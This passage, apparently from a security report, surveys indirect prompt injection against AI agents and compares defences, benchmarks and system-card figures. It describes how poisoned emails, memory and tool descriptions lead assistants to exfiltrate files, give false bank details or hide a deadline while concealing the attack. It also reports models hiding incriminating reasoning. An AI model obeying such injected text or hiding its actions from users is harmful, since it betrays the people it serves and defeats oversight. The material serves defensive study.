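| ASB (tool results and poisoned memory) | 40.2% / 71.5% | 10.4% / 45.3% | 4.2% / 67.2% |
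| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 38.1% / 67.2% | 12.3% / 44.4% | 6.1% / 65.4% |
| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3% / 62.4% | 35.2% / 40.1% | 29.4% / 61.1% |

ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took almost 13 times as long. Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using Llama3.3-70B on ASB. The argument checks provided most of the security, since attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0% without them. The reviewing model mainly helped the agent complete its tasks. Removing it barely changed attack success, but tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

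The AgentLAB result is the main reason for caution. An attacker who spreads instructions over many records can make a malicious step look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewer may then grant too much. ToolFence also can't detect when someone has tricked the user. In a separate test, it allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. It would presumably also allow payment of a bill that the attacker wrote, if the user told the agent to pay it.

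### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives builders a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as human approval. The properties resemble Willison's three, but C also covers changes, so the rule applies to deleted files and false payment requests as well as theft. An agent can also change which of these properties it has during a session. For example, it might search the web first and then open internal files, provided the program has disabled all outside communication by then.

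Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled combining A and C "safe". An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text makes it change something. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply is fair, but a builder could easily misjudge B by thinking only of private data, and so approve an agent that can edit the company's public website.

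A and B together can also be enough to cause harm. MITRE records a 2024 exercise in which Zenity sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's account and cited the email as its source. Copilot didn't need to send or change anything, because the user would make the transfer. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious outcomes, which seems too mild for a case like this.

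### The office assistant, restricted

The office assistant has all three properties, but two changes deal with all eight of its exfiltration routes.

The first is to let the assistant fetch only web addresses that the user supplied. The program, not the model, compares each address with what the user typed. Web fetching is then no longer an exit, which closes four of the eight routes. It is still an entry, though, even when the user chose the page. The chat window needs a similar rule for links and images, or it becomes an exit too. Willison recommends showing only links and images that match an approved list.

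The second change is to hold every outgoing mail until the user approves it outside the chat. This makes the other four routes harder to exploit but doesn't close them, since a tired user may approve a bad message. Mail to colleagues needs approval too, because a false request to the accounts department can do harm without leaving the company. The send-mail tool must also stay at a reviewed version, or poisoned code could add a hidden recipient after the user has approved the message.

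The restricted assistant can still summarise mail, search the company's files, read a page the user picks and draft replies. It can't follow a link in an email or do open-ended web research unless the user supplies each address. It also can't answer routine mail overnight or send a weekly report while its user is on holiday. Someone who mainly wants summaries and drafts loses little. A team that wanted its mail answered without supervision would need something closer to CaMeL or ToolFence, and would have to accept that CaMeL fails to complete some tasks or that some attacks still get past ToolFence.

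## Reducing and measuring how often attacks succeed

The restricted office assistant still shows its user any email a hijacked model drafts, so its safety depends partly on how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's text. Developers can lower that rate by training the model, screening what it reads or giving it less to read. None of these methods is guaranteed to stop every attack, so defenders also have to measure how well they work.

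### Training the model to rank its sources

Many developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text from third parties. A model trained this way should accept a new meeting time from a colleague's email but ignore an instruction in it to send contracts to a stranger.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training, in which the model learns to resist attacks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generates much of the practice material by looking for injections that work. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra, a factor of about 18. But GPT-Red was used in both the training and the tests, so Astra may do worse against attackers with a different style.

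Training is also expensive. Developers have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes (Yu, Cheng and Liu, *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, 2026). A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can add wording to the prompt, such as markers around tool results and an instruction to ignore any commands between them. This costs almost nothing but doesn't help much.

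### Screening tool results

A company can also add a classifier, usually a small model, that labels text as harmless or as a likely injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several. Three of them score every sentence of a tool result, and the program deletes the flagged sentences before the agent reads the rest.

The main drawback of filters is false alarms, because ordinary mail contains many sentences that look like instructions. Suppose a filter wrongly deletes 1% of harmless sentences. If its errors are independent, a mail of 40 sentences has a 33% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99^40). In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, PIGuard reduced it from 89.5% to 54.4%, which few companies would accept from an assistant that isn't under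 attack.

Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes, which flag suspicious tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds another classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

### Passing on less data

Most tool results contain more than the agent needs. An agent that wants someone's email address may get the whole contact card, including a notes field in which an attacker could have written something. The method that Yu and colleagues propose removes the surplus:

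1. Before a tool call, a model states what data the agent needs, what format the data should have and what values would make sense.
2. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fits, and the agent never sees the rest.
3. If the agent needs a long text, such as the body of a mail, a model reads it first while the program watches whether it tries to call a tool.
4. If it does, the program either rejects the text or has the model remove the part that triggered the call.

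The last two steps matter for the newsletter attack because summarising an email takes more than its address and date. The researchers compared the full method with simpler defences, using three attacks with fixed wording. Each cell below shows the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks, followed by the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32b |
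|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% / 61.9% | 29.8% / 83.5% |
| Markers around tool results | 23.3% / 70.1% | 25.1% / 80.4% |
| Repeating the user's request | 14.8% / 69.1% | 16.9% / 77.3% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 4.1% / 39.2% | 6.3% / 37.1% |
| Parsing and tool-call check | 0.5% / 48.5% | 0.1% / 45.4% |

Parsing beat the classifier on both measures, but it still reduced the number of tasks Qwen3-32b completed by almost half. Much of that drop came from the tool-call check used alongside it, which often flagged harmless data as a trigger and removed it. With parsing alone, Qwen3-32b completed 63.9% of ordinary tasks, and the average success rate across the three attacks was still only about 1%.

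Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a false value in the right format gets through the parser, so parsing wouldn't stop an attack like the one that gave a false address for Bob. The parser is also a language model reading the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to hijack it too. The tests provide little evidence about this risk because nobody rewrote the attacks to target this defence.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

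The figures in the table come from the AgentDojo benchmark, as do many of those for CaMeL and ToolFence. AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, so the 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals in the banking setting make 144 cases. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read. The agent then attempts the user's task with its tools, and code checks whether the attacker's action took place.

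A test of this kind needs to measure at least two things, attack success and task completion, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo therefore also measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. It is just as important to run the test without the defence for comparison. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence installed, so even a useless filter would appear to work very well on that model.

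A team could test the office assistant the same way, using dummy accounts. Before any restrictions, the assistant had eight exfiltration routes and four shorter routes to other harm. If the team tried twenty everyday requests, each with an attack on every route that request opens, it would have up to 240 test cases.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo's standard attack always uses much the same wording, so a filter can learn to recognise that wording without getting better at recognising attacks in general. Real attackers can reword an attack that fails and try again.

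AutoDojo adds an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded and has no access to the agent's model or defences. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses those results to rewrite the planted text over six rounds. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

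PIGuard still helped, since the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. GPT-4o-mini is also an old and weak model. But on the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time despite PIGuard, more often than the fixed attack did with no filter. Nasr and colleagues had reached the same general conclusion in *The attacker moves second* (2025), where much better-equipped attackers got past twelve published defences.

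The attack's success also depends heavily on how much the user's request specifies. When the request named the action and all its details, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard in 17.3% of cases. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, it succeeded in 54.2% (13 of 24 cases; an earlier version of the paper gave 64%). With so few cases, built from only four user tasks, the exact figure means little. The difference is more believable, because it also appeared in two of the three settings of a second benchmark. A plausible explanation is that when the agent is looking for things to do, the attacker's text can pass as an ordinary entry on the list, which a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag.

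According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI recommends that users give agents specific instructions instead of broad access. For the office assistant, "move my meeting with Bob to three o'clock" is a much safer request than "deal with my inbox".

Defences that restrict the agent's actions worked better. Three such systems, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request on AgentDojo. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test of that system would be stronger evidence. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

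### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

People often devise more inventive attacks than software does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

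The competition's organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters. Attackers could also read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to the office assistant would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

That seems right for a typical participant but not for the best ones, because the 3.2% is an average that includes beginners' failures. The researchers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, and these worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A team will therefore learn very little by testing a strong model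 with attacks collected from weak ones.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Even a success rate of 0.5% per attempt can be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

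Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 97% by the 18th. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for that model, with success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would give 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

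The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has an extreme example. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The formula predicts at least one success in about 66% of the scenarios, but only 7% had one.

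A tester should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. Fifteen successes might all come from one scenario, which suggests a particular weakness that the team may be able to fix, or they might be spread across fourteen, which would suggest that the model is weak almost everywhere.

For an attacker with many targets, the success rate per attempt matters more. If an email reaches 1,000 assistants and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect five hijacks, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

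### Figures from system cards

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The next table combines results from the Opus 5 card of July 2026 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September. All figures are for models that reason at length before acting. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, except in the browser tests, which allowed ten. The safeguards are probes, with auto mode in the browser tests.

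| Model, setting and date of card | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, July | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use, July | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser, July | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, coding, September | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, September | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |

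Opus 5 appears almost five times as vulnerable to attacks in September's coding tests as in July's, probably because the test changed. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to detect cybersecurity misuse, and when it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The September tests were the first to include this switch between models. Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against cybersecurity misuse therefore made the product more vulnerable to hijacking, which a buyer who looked only at the newer model's own resistance would have missed.

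On a benchmark that Gray Swan built from competition attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. In July, Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5, but it has since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Figures from different system cards are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model. OpenAI's 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra is even harder to compare with these because it comes from OpenAI's own attackers.

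### Can anyone solve the problem completely?

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its own testers found a new class of injection attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. Seven months later, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in the browser was 0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts that result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

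The strongest evidence for optimism is how fast the attack success rates fell. Without safeguards, attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 3.70% with Opus 5. With auto mode, none of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Auto mode seems to account for more of the improvement than the headline result suggests, since it had already cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%. This also supports optimism, because it suggests that layered defences can protect a fairly weak model.

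OpenAI's side can reply that a test covers only the attacks in it. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample. According to Anthropic, the attacks in its browser tests were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If that was also true in July, nobody had adapted them to Opus 5 with auto mode, and AutoDojo shows how misleading a zero from unadapted attacks can be. The basic difficulty also remains. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

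OpenAI has the stronger argument about a complete solution, because no number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail. But Anthropic's result is good evidence that attacks on a well-defended browser agent have become much harder. That is a reason to choose such a product, but not to let it make payments unsupervised.

### Detecting a hijack

Some attacks will succeed and need to be detected, but the assistant's reply is a poor place to look for them because the hijacked model writes it, and the attacker's instructions can include what to say. In one Arena scenario, a user asks the assistant for urgent mail. Planted text makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a list with nothing obviously missing.

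Most Arena scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its reply hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment test in about 53% of those, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. The published rates therefore understate how often models did something harmful.

The model reasoning that some products show isn't reliable evidence either. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

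The log of tool calls is better evidence than the model's own account because the program writes the log. It should record the user's request, every call with its full arguments, and every result, and the agent should not be able to edit it. After the newsletter attack, the log would show a request for a summary followed by a search for contracts and an email to an unknown address. The stored results would also contain the hidden paragraph, so an investigator could search for other employees who received it.

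However, Dziemian and colleagues consider tool logs too long and complex for users to inspect effectively. Software can check the logs first, for example by raising an alarm when the assistant sends mail though the user only asked for a summary, or when it writes to a new address after reading a stranger's message. Such rules produce false alarms, because users sometimes do want to write to new addresses.

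Some attacks leave little in the log. Copilot didn't need to make a suspicious call to give its user an attacker's bank details. If the assistant sends Bob's document to a false address, the log shows the expected tool, and only comparing the address with a trusted address book would reveal the problem. The stolen copies in the Postmark case would not appear in the log at all, because the poisoned code added the extra recipient after the model had made its call. To find them, the defender needs the mail service's delivery records.
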